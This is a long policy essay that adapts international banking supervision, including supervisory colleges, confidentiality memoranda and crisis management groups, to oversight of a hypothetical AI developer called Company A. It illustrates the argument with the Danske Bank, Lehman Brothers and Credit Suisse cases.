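Banks' accounts provide evidence that does not depend on supervisors' opinions. *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* followed 197 parent banks between 1995 and 2013. For each bank, the researchers worked out what share of its foreign subsidiaries' assets was in countries whose supervisors had a cooperation agreement with the home supervisor. They compared this share with the bank's Z-score, which measures its distance from insolvency:

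*Z* = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

A bank with a 1% return on assets, a standard deviation of 0.5% in that return, and equity worth 9% of its assets has a Z-score of 20. Its return would have to fall by 20 standard deviations to wipe out its equity. In the study, a one-standard-deviation increase in cooperation was associated with a 24% higher Z-score, which for this bank would mean about 25 instead of 20.

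The researchers compared each bank with its own average over time, so the result does not simply reflect a permanent difference between well-run and badly run banks. The result also held when they checked whether cooperation was likely to be the cause. For this check, they predicted cooperation from how similarly two countries vote in the UN General Assembly, which should have little to do with any one bank's health.

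Only the smaller cross-border banks benefited, though even these had average assets of $22.2 billion, according to VoxEU. The benefit persisted during the global financial crisis, when one might expect cooperation to break down.

This is good evidence for cooperation in general but weaker evidence for colleges, because the main result combines several types of agreement. The researchers could identify the type for 441 pairs of countries, and for 220 of these a college was the closest form of cooperation. The rest had a memorandum on sharing information, an agreement on handling crises or a common supervisor. The Z-score is also a rough measure. The researchers calculated its standard deviation over only three years, so one unusual year can change the score a great deal.

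When countries are left out, banks shift risk to them. In *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage*, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner examined 268 agreements and estimated that this shifting distorted a country's foreign lending by 21% on average. The Systemic Risk Centre notes that banks shifted less risk to a country if it had strict supervision or its own agreement with the home supervisor. The excluded countries also benefited in one way, because some of their better firms could borrow on easier terms.

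VoxEU also reports that the benefit of cooperation grew as agreements covered more of a bank's foreign assets. Both findings give a home supervisor reason to include a wide outer group of members, even if the core has to stay small.

### Members of a college for Company A

No government has set up a college for an AI developer. The design below adapts the banking model to Company A and again assumes an American home authority with full legal powers.

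India is the hardest case for membership. Company A has no staff or property there, and its Indian users may pay very little, so a test based on assets or revenue would leave India out. The table compares two other tests, assuming the company has 400 million users in total, and adds New Zealand as an example of a small country.

| | Share of Company A's users | Share of the population that uses its model | What the company has there |
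|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 29% | Head office and training |
| European Union | 25% | 22% | Subsidiary and copies of the weights |
| United Kingdom | 5% | 29% | Research office |
| India | 20% | 5% | Nothing |
| New Zealand | 0.4% | 30% | Nothing |

The core of the college should include any country, or bloc such as the EU, with at least 10% of the company's users. This admits India and limits the core to at most ten members on this basis. If the home authority instead went by the share of each country's population that uses the company's products, it would admit New Zealand before India, although a flaw could reach 50 times as many people in India. A country should also qualify if the company trains models or does frontier research there, which admits the UK.

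The core would then consist of the American home authority, the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and a body chosen by India, perhaps its AI safety institute. A fixed threshold would also prevent the home authority from quietly excluding a country with which its government was having a trade dispute.

Countries where Company A only stores copies of the weights would join a variable group on security, where Irish officials, for example, could discuss the servers in Ireland. If these countries joined the core instead, Company A could enlarge it, and make its discussions less candid, just by renting servers in more countries.

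New Zealand would join the wider group, which would be open to any country where at least a fifth of the population uses the model or where hospitals or power companies depend on it. The home authority should be generous in admitting other countries, because a developer that knew which countries were outside the college might test its riskier features there first, much as banks move risky lending to places with less supervision.

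User numbers would come mainly from Company A, which may not know how many people use its model through a reseller. The home authority would also need the resellers' figures.

### The college's year

The 2017 Basel report recommends planning the work before, during, after and between meetings. For Company A, a year might look like this.

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| January | Each host sends the home authority its main concerns. Company A describes its plans for training and release. |
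| February | The home authority circulates the agenda and papers, at least three weeks before the meeting. |
| March | The core meets for two days in San Francisco. On the first day it questions the managers who decide on releases. On the second, the authorities compare their own assessments in private. |
| April | The home authority sends Company A a list of problems with a deadline for fixing each one, and briefs the wider group. |
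| May to September | Members carry out joint work. |
| October | The core and the wider group meet online to discuss the results and Company A's replies. |

To keep the hosts from becoming passive, each core member would write down its own estimate of the main risks before seeing the home authority's. Hosts would also ask their questions first.

A yearly cycle is too slow on its own, because a developer may release several models in a year. The home authority would therefore send the core its findings on each new frontier model before Company A used it internally. Any core member could then call a meeting within two days.

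Joint work should focus on matters that no single authority could examine well. India could lead a test of whether criminals can use the model for fraud in Hindi and Tamil, while the EU AI Office ran the same test in French and Polish. British and American staff could review the records of how researchers in London use unreleased models. American and Irish inspectors could check whether the servers in Ireland are as secure as those in Texas. Each authority would remain responsible for its own conclusions, so the AI Office could not blame the Indian team for a flaw that both had missed.

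Suppose India wanted to delay a model and the United States did not. The home authority would have to answer India's reasons in writing within ten days, an arrangement that borrows the EU's use of deadlines. The members could also ask a panel of outside experts for a non-binding opinion, but the core would not vote on the dispute. If India was still unconvinced, it could keep the model off its own market as far as its laws and technology allowed.

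The members should agree at the start how they will judge the college. They should count how many of the problems raised by hosts were fixed on time by Company A, and how often members changed their estimates after seeing one another's evidence. These counts would be more useful than the number of meetings, which would be a poor measure given the EBA's experience. If the estimates never changed and the company fixed only what the home authority had found by itself, the hosts would be adding little to the oversight.

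### What already exists

The American and British institutes have come closest to this kind of joint work. They signed a memorandum in April 2024 and later that year jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each test covered a single model and had the developer's consent. A college would also follow the company between releases, and would include the EU and India, which could otherwise see only what the two institutes chose to publish or pass on.

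A wider network of institutes held its first meeting in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not India. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to find out why their results differed. This is useful preparation for a college, whose members need comparable results. But Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, so the testers needed no confidential access to it. The network works on testing methods and does not make any member responsible for assembling a full picture of any one company.

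Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief from Oxford, proposed ways for the EU AI Office and the UK institute to work together. They sorted possible tasks into four levels:

- collaboration, such as testing released models together
- coordination, such as agreeing who evaluates which systems
- communication, such as passing on reports of incidents
- separation, for work that involves sensitive information

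They also suggested paying researchers to spend time in both offices, which would be a cheap way to build the trust that bank supervisors consider essential. The main gap is that both bodies are hosts for an American developer, so neither can supply what a home authority knows. The brief also generally recommends keeping tests separate when they need sensitive information or special access to a model. Its reason is sound, since every extra reader makes a leak more likely. But most of the evidence about an unreleased model is sensitive, and core colleges exist largely to share such material.

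Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025), who both work at Italy's central bank, think a comprehensive international agreement on AI is unlikely soon. In *From principles to practice*, they would rather have existing authorities, such as those for finance, data protection and competition, first learn to work together within each country. Their main example is Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together four regulators. In 2023 the forum launched an international network with similar forums in other countries, including Australia, Ireland and the Netherlands. Borgogno and Perrazzelli hope such contacts will grow into a "community of practice" that shares knowledge, data and tools.

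These forums deal with AI across the whole economy, so they have no home authority for a particular developer and no one who must examine all its risks. But an American forum could bring together the information that federal and state bodies each hold on Company A, as far as secrecy rules allowed. Company A's college would need something like this before its first meeting, because otherwise the home authority could give the hosts only part of what American officials already know.

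## Sharing confidential information

Members of Company A's college would mostly want secret information from one another. The company does not publish the test results that show how its model could help an attacker, and an authority that holds them may break its own country's law by sending them abroad. Bank supervisors have the same problem with loan files and inspection reports, and have made legal arrangements to deal with it.

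### Secrecy laws and memoranda

A bank opens its files to examiners partly because the law stops them from repeating what they read. If a supervisor revealed that a bank was short of cash, depositors might withdraw their money and turn a manageable problem into a failure. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive therefore requires professional secrecy from everyone who works or has worked for a bank supervisor. With a few exceptions, they may disclose what they learn only in a summary that does not identify any bank.

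In Denmark, officials who break their duty of confidentiality commit a crime, and the duty also binds anyone who receives the confidential information. When the Danish supervisor gave its minister a report with confidential passages in January 2019, it had to point out that the minister could not lawfully disclose them either.

Most secrecy laws contain a conditional exception for foreign supervisors, because a college would be pointless without one. Two supervisors usually write a memorandum of understanding that sets out how they will meet the conditions, what they will share, how they will protect it and what the recipient may do with it. The Basel Committee describes such a memorandum as a promise of intent that need not be legally binding. It cannot override a secrecy law, so the supervisors can share only what their laws already permit.

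Most memoranda have two parties, so a college of ten supervisors would need 45 to connect every pair. Where some are missing, the committee suggests amending existing ones or having the members sign a confidentiality agreement for that college. It also says the lack of a memorandum should not stop supervisors from sharing information if the law allows it.

Limits on how a supervisor uses and passes on shared information matter as much as the permission to share it. Suppose Canada's supervisor tells Chile's that it has found errors in how the Toronto bank measures its risks. Chile's supervisor can use this to question the local subsidiary. If a Chilean parliamentary committee then demands the information, a typical memorandum would require Chile's supervisor to ask Canada's before handing it over, or at least to warn Canada's if Chilean law compels disclosure. EU law is stricter about information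 that one member state's supervisor has obtained from another. That information can go to a country outside the EU only with the express agreement of the supervisor that supplied it, and only for the purposes that supervisor agreed to.

Before signing a memorandum, a supervisor should apply three tests from the Basel guidelines.

- **Materiality:** do the two countries have enough cross-border banking business, now or in prospect, to justify an agreement?
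- **Equivalence:** does the other country's law protect confidential information as well as one's own?
- **Reliability:** can the other authority protect and share information in practice, judging by its record and by the credibility of its country's courts and politics?

The third test is the hardest to apply, because a ministry may leak confidential information even in a country with an excellent secrecy law. The test also requires a public body to judge another country's politics, which officials are reluctant to do in writing.

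The committee lists 15 kinds of information that a college might share, including risk assessments, inspection plans, findings from auditors and assessments of a bank's defences against money laundering. If the core college takes a decision that may affect a host outside it, the home supervisor should tell that host promptly.

### Why supervisors still hold back

A supervisor that is legally allowed to share information may still prefer not to. The World Bank study *Cross border banking supervision* (D'Hulster, 2011) examined how the usual division of work between home and host affects each supervisor's incentives to share. Their interests conflict more as the bank weakens. If the countries have not agreed beforehand how to wind the bank up and who will bear the losses, cooperation breaks down.

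Home and host supervisors can each have a reason to withhold information from the other. Suppose a bank's Chilean subsidiary has lent $400 million to its parent in Toronto, and the Canadian supervisor learns that the parent may soon run short of cash. If it tells the Chilean supervisor, that supervisor can order the subsidiary to call in the loan. This would protect Chilean depositors but take $400 million from the parent when it may already be short of cash. The Canadian supervisor therefore has a reason to wait until it is certain of the shortage, by which time the subsidiary may be unable to recover the money. The Chilean supervisor has a similar reason to hide losses at the subsidiary, because the Canadian supervisor might tell the parent to stop supporting it.

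In good times neither supervisor has much to lose by being open. A college can therefore run smoothly for years, and its members can honestly call it a success, without anyone learning whether it would work in a crisis. D'Hulster concluded that promoting good practice in colleges was not enough, and that governments had to reconsider how duties were divided together with their plans for failing banks.

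The argument is mostly theoretical, but the failures of 2008 fit it. Ahmad Fontán, Beck, D'Hulster and colleagues (2019), in *Banking Supervision and Resolution in the EU*, judged that colleges had been inadequate for large banks in distress and noted that worldwide reforms since 2008 still relied on voluntary cooperation.

An AI developer's home authority has the same reason to hold back bad news, since hosts might respond by blocking the model. The home authority would be more willing to warn hosts if they had already agreed what they would do with the information.

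### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

D'Hulster's explanation does not cover what went wrong at Danske Bank, which was not failing and whose supervisors shared information about it fairly freely. In early 2007 Danske, Denmark's largest bank, bought a Finnish bank with an Estonian subsidiary, which it turned into a branch the next year. Between 2007 and 2015 the Estonian office had about 15,000 customers from outside the Baltic states, many of them from Russia and other former Soviet countries.

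These customers moved about 1,500 billion Danish kroner (€200 billion) through the branch, according to a report by Denmark's financial supervisor, the Danish FSA (2019), on its own handling of the case. That figure covers all their payments, and investigators hired by the bank considered a large part of them suspicious. The branch kept its own computer systems, which made it hard for head office to monitor the payments. In 2013 these customers brought in 99% of the branch's profit before loan losses.

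The first foreign warning came in June 2007, when the Russian central bank told the Danish and Estonian supervisors that the Estonian bank's clients "permanently participate in financial transactions of doubtful origin", worth billions of roubles a month. Guarascio (2019) reported the warning for Reuters in *Supervisors ignored Russian warnings over money laundering at Danske*, drawing on a confidential document from the European Banking Authority's investigation. The table shows what the authorities told one another after that.

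| Date | Message | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | Russia warns Denmark and Estonia | Denmark asks Danske's head of legal affairs and its chief auditor, who report no problems. It tells Estonia so. |
| October 2009 | Estonia tells Denmark that its latest inspection found no serious shortcomings | Denmark sees no reason to doubt this. |
| January 2012 | Estonia tells Denmark it is worried about the number of foreign customers | Denmark questions Danske twice and forwards the answers, with its preliminary view that the controls are satisfactory. |
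| February to April 2013 | Russia sends Estonia a second warning with a list of customers, and Estonia contacts Denmark | Danske refers to its answer from 2012. Denmark passes this on, suggests an inspection and offers to take part. Estonia checks the listed customers and finds no significant breaches. |
| February to April 2014 | Estonia tells Denmark about two planned inspections and asks for comments | Denmark thanks Estonia for the first letter and asks for a summary of the results. Estonia has no record of a reply to the second. |
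| February 2015 | Estonia sends Denmark the results | Estonia orders changes that year, and by January 2016 Danske has closed the department that served most of these customers. |

In the second letter, the Russian central bank put the suspicious transactions at more than $3 billion in 2011 and 2012 alone. The EBA's investigators concluded that the two supervisors took no meaningful immediate action.

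By the standards of the Basel guidelines on sharing information, the Estonian and Danish supervisors of Danske Bank's Estonian branch did quite well until 2014. The Estonian supervisor inspected the branch four times between 2007 and 2014, and after the first inspection it ordered better checks on new foreign customers. The Danish supervisor says it answered every letter about the branch's money-laundering risks.

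The Danish and Estonian supervisors did much worse at checking what they were told. In 2007, 2012 and 2013 the Danish supervisor asked Danske about a foreign authority's suspicion and passed the bank's answer back. In 2007 one of the two people it asked was the executive responsible for preventing money laundering, whose own work was in question. In 2009 the Estonian supervisor found that the precautions at Danske's Estonian branch were in line with the highest international standards, and each supervisor was then reassured by the other. By all accounts, branch employees were deceiving both head office and the Estonian inspectors. Danish examiners visited the branch in 2009 and 2011, but only to look at its lending.

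The same habit affected a third country, the United States. In 2012 Danske wanted to open a branch in New York, and the US central bank was concerned about orders that the Danish supervisor had given Danske over money laundering in its Danish business. In November the Danish supervisor wrote a letter, with an English version for the Americans, confirming on the basis of information from Danske that the bank had complied. When the supervisor inspected Danske in 2015, it found that the bank had not fully complied with several of the orders.

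The most important information did not reach the supervisors. In December 2013 a manager at the branch warned head office of possible money laundering. Danske's internal auditors and an outside firm confirmed serious problems in 2014, but Danske did not inform the Danish supervisor until January 2015. It never volunteered that its answers in 2012 and 2013 had been misleading.

The 2014 inspections succeeded because the Estonian inspectors compared the branch's written procedures with what its staff did. They found that staff were not following the procedures or making the necessary checks on foreign customers, and they wrote a report of more than 300 pages. By then, seven years had passed since the first Russian letter, but nobody reviewed the old transactions until September 2017, after newspapers had begun to report on them.

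The authorities passed on the information and did act on it, but mainly by asking the bank. They had some excuse in 2007, when relations between Russia and Estonia were tense and officials might reasonably have doubted Moscow's motives. But those doubts were a reason to check the claim independently, and the bank was the source least able to settle it.

### Two descriptions of one duty

As late as May 2018, the two supervisors publicly agreed on their duties. They explained in a joint statement that the host supervises a branch's compliance with the rules on money laundering, while the home supervisor oversees the whole group's policies. They cited an EU directive that member states did not have to apply until 2017, two years after Danske had begun to close the business.

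In January 2019 the Danish supervisor claimed that the same division had applied since 2007. It said that Estonia was responsible for preventing money laundering in Estonia, and that its own job was to fit Estonia's findings into its supervision of the group. According to ERR News' *Estonian financial supervision authority rejects blame in Danske case*, the Estonian supervisor rejected this and replied that the earlier directive had not divided the work. It argued that the home supervisor was also responsible for controls against money laundering, because a branch is part of the parent bank and these controls are part of how a bank governs itself. It also thought that the unusually large income from foreign customers should have alerted the Danish supervisor.

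On 20 February 2019 the Danish government published two of the letters, including the favourable Estonian letter of 2009, after its legal adviser found that this would not break Danish secrecy law. Finantsinspektsioon (2019), the Estonian supervisor, complained that Denmark had published its letter without its consent and that the selection was misleading, and released details of other letters in reply. So whether a supervisor's frank letter to a foreign counterpart stays confidential depends on how the recipient's lawyers interpret their own country's law, perhaps ten years later.

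Estonia's strongest point was that EU banking law let the Danish supervisor inspect Danske's Estonian branch at any time if it gave notice. Denmark had asked to join an Estonian inspection when it could have carried out its own. In *Comment re. Estonia* (2019), the Danish FSA answered that Estonia had belonged to Danske's supervisory college since it began in 2009 and had never objected there to the division of duties. From 2013, Danish and Estonian officials jointly wrote a passage on money-laundering supervision at the branch for the college's yearly risk assessments.

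Each supervisor described the other's powers better than its own. Estonia could order the branch to change without Denmark's help, and did so in 2015. In February 2019 it told Danske to close the branch within eight months, complaining that the home supervisor had "handled the bank softly". Denmark could examine the bank's controls from Copenhagen or in Tallinn. Either supervisor could have stopped the business years earlier, but each had a plausible reason to think the other was dealing with it.

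Secrecy also made the Danish investigation harder. The Danish supervisor at first avoided contacting the manager who had raised the alarm, because this would have revealed that it was investigating the bank. It received his warnings from Danske instead. When it later approached him directly, he did not want to talk.

### The inquiry that ended in a vote

In September 2018 the European Commission asked the EBA to investigate whether the two supervisors had broken EU law. A panel of the EBA's chair and six national supervisors proposed finding several breaches between 2007 and 2014. The EBA's board, which consists of senior officials from all the national supervisors, rejected the proposal on 16 April 2019, and the EBA closed the case.

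The EBA's interim chair set out the reasons in a letter to the Commission, *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019). Several board members accepted, with hindsight, that there had been failings, but did not think these failings broke the law. Many thought the duties to supervise and cooperate were too unclear and too conditional for anyone to have breached them.

The voting record stayed secret until 2021. MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021) reports that only France had supported the finding, while 13 countries, including Denmark and Estonia, had voted against it and the other 14 had abstained or were absent. Jesper Berg, the head of the Danish supervisor, said that the two countries' votes followed the rules at the time, and that the size of the majority showed there had been no breach.

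The two votes did not change the result, since it would have been 11 to 1 without them. But the other voters also had an interest, because a finding against Denmark and Estonia would have set a standard for their own work. The European Court of Auditors later recommended rules to stop board members from trying to influence the panel during an inquiry. The EU has since created a separate agency to combat money laundering.

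The board's legal argument may still have been right. If so, the rules were seriously flawed, because supervisors had worked for years under a duty to cooperate that nobody could enforce. Members of an AI college should avoid a general promise to "cooperate closely". They could instead promise that whoever receives a warning will check it against evidence that does not come from the company, and report the result by a fixed date. People from outside the authorities involved should judge whether a promise has been broken.

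### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit software flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could make their own systems more secure. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model early. EU bodies had no access for weeks, and the Commission complained.

Anthropic reportedly told the EU that it had to consult the US government before sharing the model. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its own models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to use Mythos, but its access was then delayed.

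Anthropic had a reasonable case for caution. A thief or a careless official could do great damage with such a model, and each new group of users gives thieves another way to reach it. The company also could not safely ignore its own government on a matter of national security, as became clear two months later when the US government used export controls to cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models.

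The Commission's complaint was reasonable too. European hospitals and power companies run much of the same software as American ones, and attackers with a similar model would not wait for the Commission to get access. The Commission was about to become the legal supervisor of such models in the EU. Yet a British institute with no statutory powers saw Mythos first, because a company and perhaps a foreign government had chosen it. OpenAI's offer suggests that sharing a powerful model with the Commission was possible in principle, but not that sharing Mythos would have been equally safe.

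The EU plainly passed the Basel test of materiality, but there was no agreed procedure for judging equivalence and reliability, that is, whether an EU body could protect the model. The British institute had tested Anthropic's models since 2024 and had a memorandum with its American counterpart, which probably made it easier to trust. EU bodies could not build such a record without first being given some access. A college could solve this by giving new members less dangerous material first and widening their access as they showed they could protect it.

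The Commission's enforcement powers have come into force since the spring, so it no longer has to wait for an invitation to examine a model on the EU market. Its powers are less certain over a model that a developer keeps to itself or shares with a few partners outside the EU. They also do not settle what happens if the US government forbids a company to hand over what the Commission demands. Anthropic could not then obey both, and the US and the EU would have to resolve the conflict between themselves.

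### A schedule for Company A

Company A's college could prevent much of this by deciding in advance who receives which information. The schedule below again assumes an American home authority with full legal powers and a core of four members.

| Item | Who receives it | Reason | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | All members, at the same time | Any country may be affected next, and a short notice is of little use to an attacker | The notice leaves out the method of attack. Members may pass it to police, hospitals and others who need it. |
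| Evaluation summaries | All members | A country outside the core cannot ask about a risk it has never heard of | The summary gives a result for each type of risk, without the test questions or the model's answers. |
| Full dangerous-capability results | Core only | Hosts need the evidence to challenge the home authority's judgement, but the same pages could guide an attacker | Named officials read them on a secure site. Each copy carries a hidden mark that would identify the source of a leak. |
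| Model access | Core only, for agreed tests | Hosts can repeat the home authority's tests and add their own, such as fraud in Hindi | Testers use the model over a recorded connection and cannot copy its weights. |
| Security details | Home authority. A host sees only those for servers on its territory. | A list of weak points helps a thief more than it helps a distant supervisor | The home authority tells the core each year whether the company meets an agreed standard, and an inspector from one host checks the work. |

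One reason to share some items only with the core is that a leak becomes more likely as more authorities receive them. Suppose each authority has a 1% chance of leaking a document in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 3.9% for a core of four and 18.2% for a college of 20. The added risk is worth taking for an incident notice, but probably not for a working method of attacking a hospital's computers, because a summary and a list of urgent repairs would serve most of the other 16 members almost as well.

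A country outside the core could still ask a core member to run a test for it. New Zealand, for example, might want to know whether the model can break into a control system that its power companies use. Britain could run the test and tell New Zealand the result, without giving it access to the model.

Before receiving the core's material, each authority would have to show that it met the tests of equivalence and reliability. Its law should punish officials who leak, including after they leave their jobs, and protect the documents from freedom of information requests. The memorandum should also limit the use of dangerous-capability results to safety oversight, and forbid an authority from handing them to its country's own hackers or to a rival developer. This condition has no close parallel in banking. It should also apply to the American authority when hosts send it their findings. However,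 the other authorities might never discover a breach, and the main penalty would be to stop sharing with the country responsible.

Three further rules would deal with the problems that arose in banking. The first, which follows from D'Hulster's work, is that the home authority should send results on a fixed date, such as ten days after it finishes testing, whatever they show. If it could choose the date, it would be tempted to delay bad results, and the hosts would soon learn to treat any delay as a sign of them.

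The second rule, drawn from the Danske case, is that every document should state whether its contents are the company's own account, records that an authority has checked, or the result of an authority's own test. A Danish letter labelled "according to the bank" would have reassured the Federal Reserve much less.

The third is that a named official should be responsible for each warning. Suppose India reports that criminals are using Company A's model to imitate bank staff on the telephone. The home authority would have two days to name the official and ten to report what that official had found in the company's records. It could ask Company A for an explanation, but could not close the case just by forwarding the reply. If India was dissatisfied, it could ask another core member to check the same records. This would take a lot of staff time, so the rule should cover only warnings that a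 member formally marks as serious.

The schedule would not work with the current American scheme, which uses a classified test to decide which models to cover. The home authority could not share a classified score under a memorandum with India or the EU. Unless the US government declassified the score, the authority would have to run a separate evaluation whose results it could share, and agree with the security agencies beforehand that they would not classify those results too.

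## Preparing for a failure or incident that crosses borders

An agreed schedule for sharing information is easiest to keep when nothing is wrong. When a company is failing, officials have only hours to act, and each government wants to protect its own people first. Cooperation between bank supervisors broke down under this pressure over one weekend in September 2008.

### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, had $639 billion of assets and almost 3,000 companies in about 50 countries. Its managers ran it as a single business, so a trader in London might record a deal in the books of a Lehman company in New York. Each evening the parent company in New York collected spare cash from its subsidiaries, and each morning it sent back what they needed for the day.

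The home supervisor was the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), under a scheme that the large investment banks joined voluntarily. It had created the scheme in 2004, partly because European law required foreign groups to have adequate consolidated supervision at home. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the scheme eleven days after Lehman failed, saying the crisis had shown that voluntary regulation did not work.

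On Friday 12 September, Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary, and Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gathered the heads of Wall Street's biggest banks to arrange a rescue of Lehman. By Saturday night the likely buyer was Barclays, a British bank. Someone had to guarantee Lehman's trades from Monday until the sale was complete, which could take weeks. British listing rules required Barclays' shareholders to vote before the bank gave such a guarantee. Britain's FSA would not waive the vote, the US government would not give the guarantee itself, and the sale collapsed on Sunday.

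The two governments later disagreed about what they had told each other. American officials said the British position surprised them on Sunday, while the FSA maintained that it had raised its concerns earlier. Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, had told Paulson on Friday that he was worried about the risk to Barclays. Paulson wrote in a memoir that he took this for ordinary caution and only later saw it as a warning. The governments were discovering a legal obstacle over a weekend that their staff could have found months earlier.

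Lehman's parent company filed for bankruptcy at about 1:45 on Monday morning in New York, which was 6:45 in London. Its main European subsidiary, Lehman Brothers International (Europe), had sent its cash to New York on Friday as usual, reportedly about $8 billion, and none of it came back. Under British law, the subsidiary's directors risked personal liability if they kept trading with no prospect of paying its debts. Shortly before 8 a.m. a judge put it into administration, a British insolvency procedure. The Federal Reserve kept lending to Lehman's New York brokerage so that it could open that morning and sell most of its business to Barclays, but nobody had made a similar arrangement for London.

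Germany's supervisor froze Lehman's Frankfurt bank the same day, and Japan's ordered the Tokyo brokerage to suspend business. The group eventually went through more than 75 separate proceedings. Each administrator had a legal duty to one company's creditors, so companies that had worked as one business now claimed money from one another. Barclays and the Japanese bank Nomura had bought parts of the group, and with them many of the staff and computer systems the administrators needed to work out who owned what. In 2009 administrators in several countries signed a protocol on sharing information, but the London administrators declined to join.

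Hedge funds and other clients had tens of billions of dollars in assets at the London company, and many could not sell them as markets fell. Olivant, an investment firm, lost access to its 2.8% stake in the Swiss bank UBS. The London company had also placed about $1 billion of clients' cash with the Frankfurt bank, and the German freeze trapped it there. In New York, a trustee moved more than 100,000 customer accounts, worth about $92 billion, to other firms within weeks. The New York clients fared better mainly because their brokerage had cash and a buyer.

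By 2014 the London administrators had repaid ordinary creditors in full, and later paid interest. This suggests the London company had enough assets when it failed but lacked cash and information, though rising markets after 2009 also helped the administrators repay creditors. Its clients still lost the use of their money for years. The parent's bondholders got back less than half of what it owed them, and better coordination could not have prevented all of that loss.

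Estimates of the losses caused by Lehman Brothers' disorderly bankruptcy vary widely. Alvarez & Marsal, the firm that managed the bankrupt parent company, calculated in 2008 that the sudden filing had destroyed as much as $75 billion in value. In 2011 the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation estimated that, with the powers it gained after the crisis, it could have recovered 97 cents per dollar for the parent's ordinary creditors. That figure seems optimistic, because it assumes months of preparation and a willing buyer, and the agency was arguing for the value of its own new powers. It is more believable that an orderly process would have reduced losses than that it would have saved as much as either estimate implies.

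### Crisis management groups and the Key Attributes

In 2009 the G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors. In 2011 the Board adopted its *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions*. Resolution means that officials take control of a failing bank and keep its essential services running, while its shareholders and creditors bear the losses.

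Many of the Key Attributes answer a problem that Lehman exposed:

- Each country should have an authority with the power to replace a bank's managers, sell its business or turn its debts into shares.
- That authority should be able to stop the bank's trading partners from cancelling contracts for a short time, usually no more than two working days.
- The law should keep clients' assets separate and allow officials to transfer them quickly.
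- Officials should have a legal mandate to seek a cooperative solution with foreign authorities.
- Each bank whose failure could damage the world's financial system should have a resolution plan, and the authorities should regularly check that the plan could work.

A crisis management group prepares the plan for each of these banks. The group includes central banks, finance ministries and resolution authorities as well as supervisors, because a supervisor usually cannot lend money or commit taxpayers' funds. Its members sign a cooperation agreement for that bank, which sets out their roles and the information they will share before and during a crisis. Like an ordinary memorandum, the agreement is not normally legally binding.

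For many banking groups, the plan is to impose all the losses on the parent company. Suppose a parent has $10 billion of shareholders' money and $12 billion of bonds that officials can turn into shares, and the group loses $13 billion. The shareholders lose everything and the bondholders lose $3 billion. The other $9 billion of bonds becomes new capital, and the bondholders own the bank. The group's subsidiaries in London and Tokyo can open on Monday because they never enter insolvency proceedings. In October 2014 the heads of the American and British treasuries and central banks met in Washington to rehearse the failure of a large bank.

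The weakest part of the arrangement is the handover from the supervisory college to the crisis management group. The college deals with a bank that is operating normally, and the crisis group takes over when the bank may be about to fail. But the Basel Committee admits that the moment when the home supervisor should make this handover "is not necessarily clear" and depends on the bank's circumstances. A home supervisor that fears a panic, or hopes the bank will recover, can keep the matter in the college until it is too late for host supervisors to prepare.

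Hosts outside the crisis group depend even more on the home supervisor. The Basel guidelines recommend keeping an emergency contact list for briefing these hosts and regularly updating them on the main parts of the plan. According to the guidelines, the law may also stop the home supervisor from sharing information in a crisis, when a host would need it most. For smaller banks with no crisis group, the college itself should write a plan that covers central banks, finance ministries and deposit insurers.

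### Credit Suisse

Switzerland had one of the best-prepared plans for a bank failure when Credit Suisse, its second-largest bank, nearly failed in March 2023. Customers had withdrawn CHF 138 billion of deposits in the last quarter of 2022. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor and resolution authority, had been working with American and British authorities since the autumn. Credit Suisse had issued about CHF 73 billion of bonds that FINMA could write off or turn into shares, and FINMA had a resolution order ready for the weekend of 18 and 19 March.

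The Swiss government did not use the plan. It arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse for CHF 3 billion and used emergency powers to let the sale go ahead without shareholder votes. It also guaranteed up to CHF 100 billion of central bank loans to Credit Suisse and agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses. FINMA wrote off CHF 16 billion of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, although shareholders, who normally lose their money first, received something. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the write-off was unlawful, and FINMA said it would appeal.

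Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, argued that carrying out the plan in such nervous markets would have caused an international financial crisis. Nobody had ever carried out such a plan for a bank of Credit Suisse's size, and American banks had been failing for a week. She may have been right, but rejecting the plan left Switzerland with a bank whose assets were about twice the country's annual output.

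In a review that October, the Financial Stability Board concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative and that cooperation within the core of the crisis group had gone well. It wanted authorities to communicate better with countries outside that core. It also found unresolved legal problems in turning the bonds into shares across borders, including under American securities law.

The Board wrote the standards that the plan followed, so it is not a neutral judge. Still, in clear contrast to Lehman, American, British and Swiss officials knew one another's positions, the bank opened on Monday, and its foreign companies stayed out of insolvency. The preparation gave Switzerland a real choice but gave the hosts no say in it. A host that helps to write a plan should also prepare for the home authority to depart from it.

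### The Vienna Initiative

In early 2009, Western European groups owned most of the banks in central and eastern Europe. The danger was that these groups, each deciding separately, would all cut their lending at once and cause the collapse that each of them feared.

Consider a bank with €5 billion of loans in Romania. If it stays and the other banks stay too, it loses €0.1 billion. If it stays and they leave, the economy collapses and it loses €1.5 billion. Leaving costs €0.5 billion whatever the others do. If *q* is the chance that the others stay, the bank does better by staying when

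0.1*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*) < 0.5

which means that *q* must be above 71%. A bank that thinks the chance is 60% will leave, even though every bank would be better off if they all stayed.

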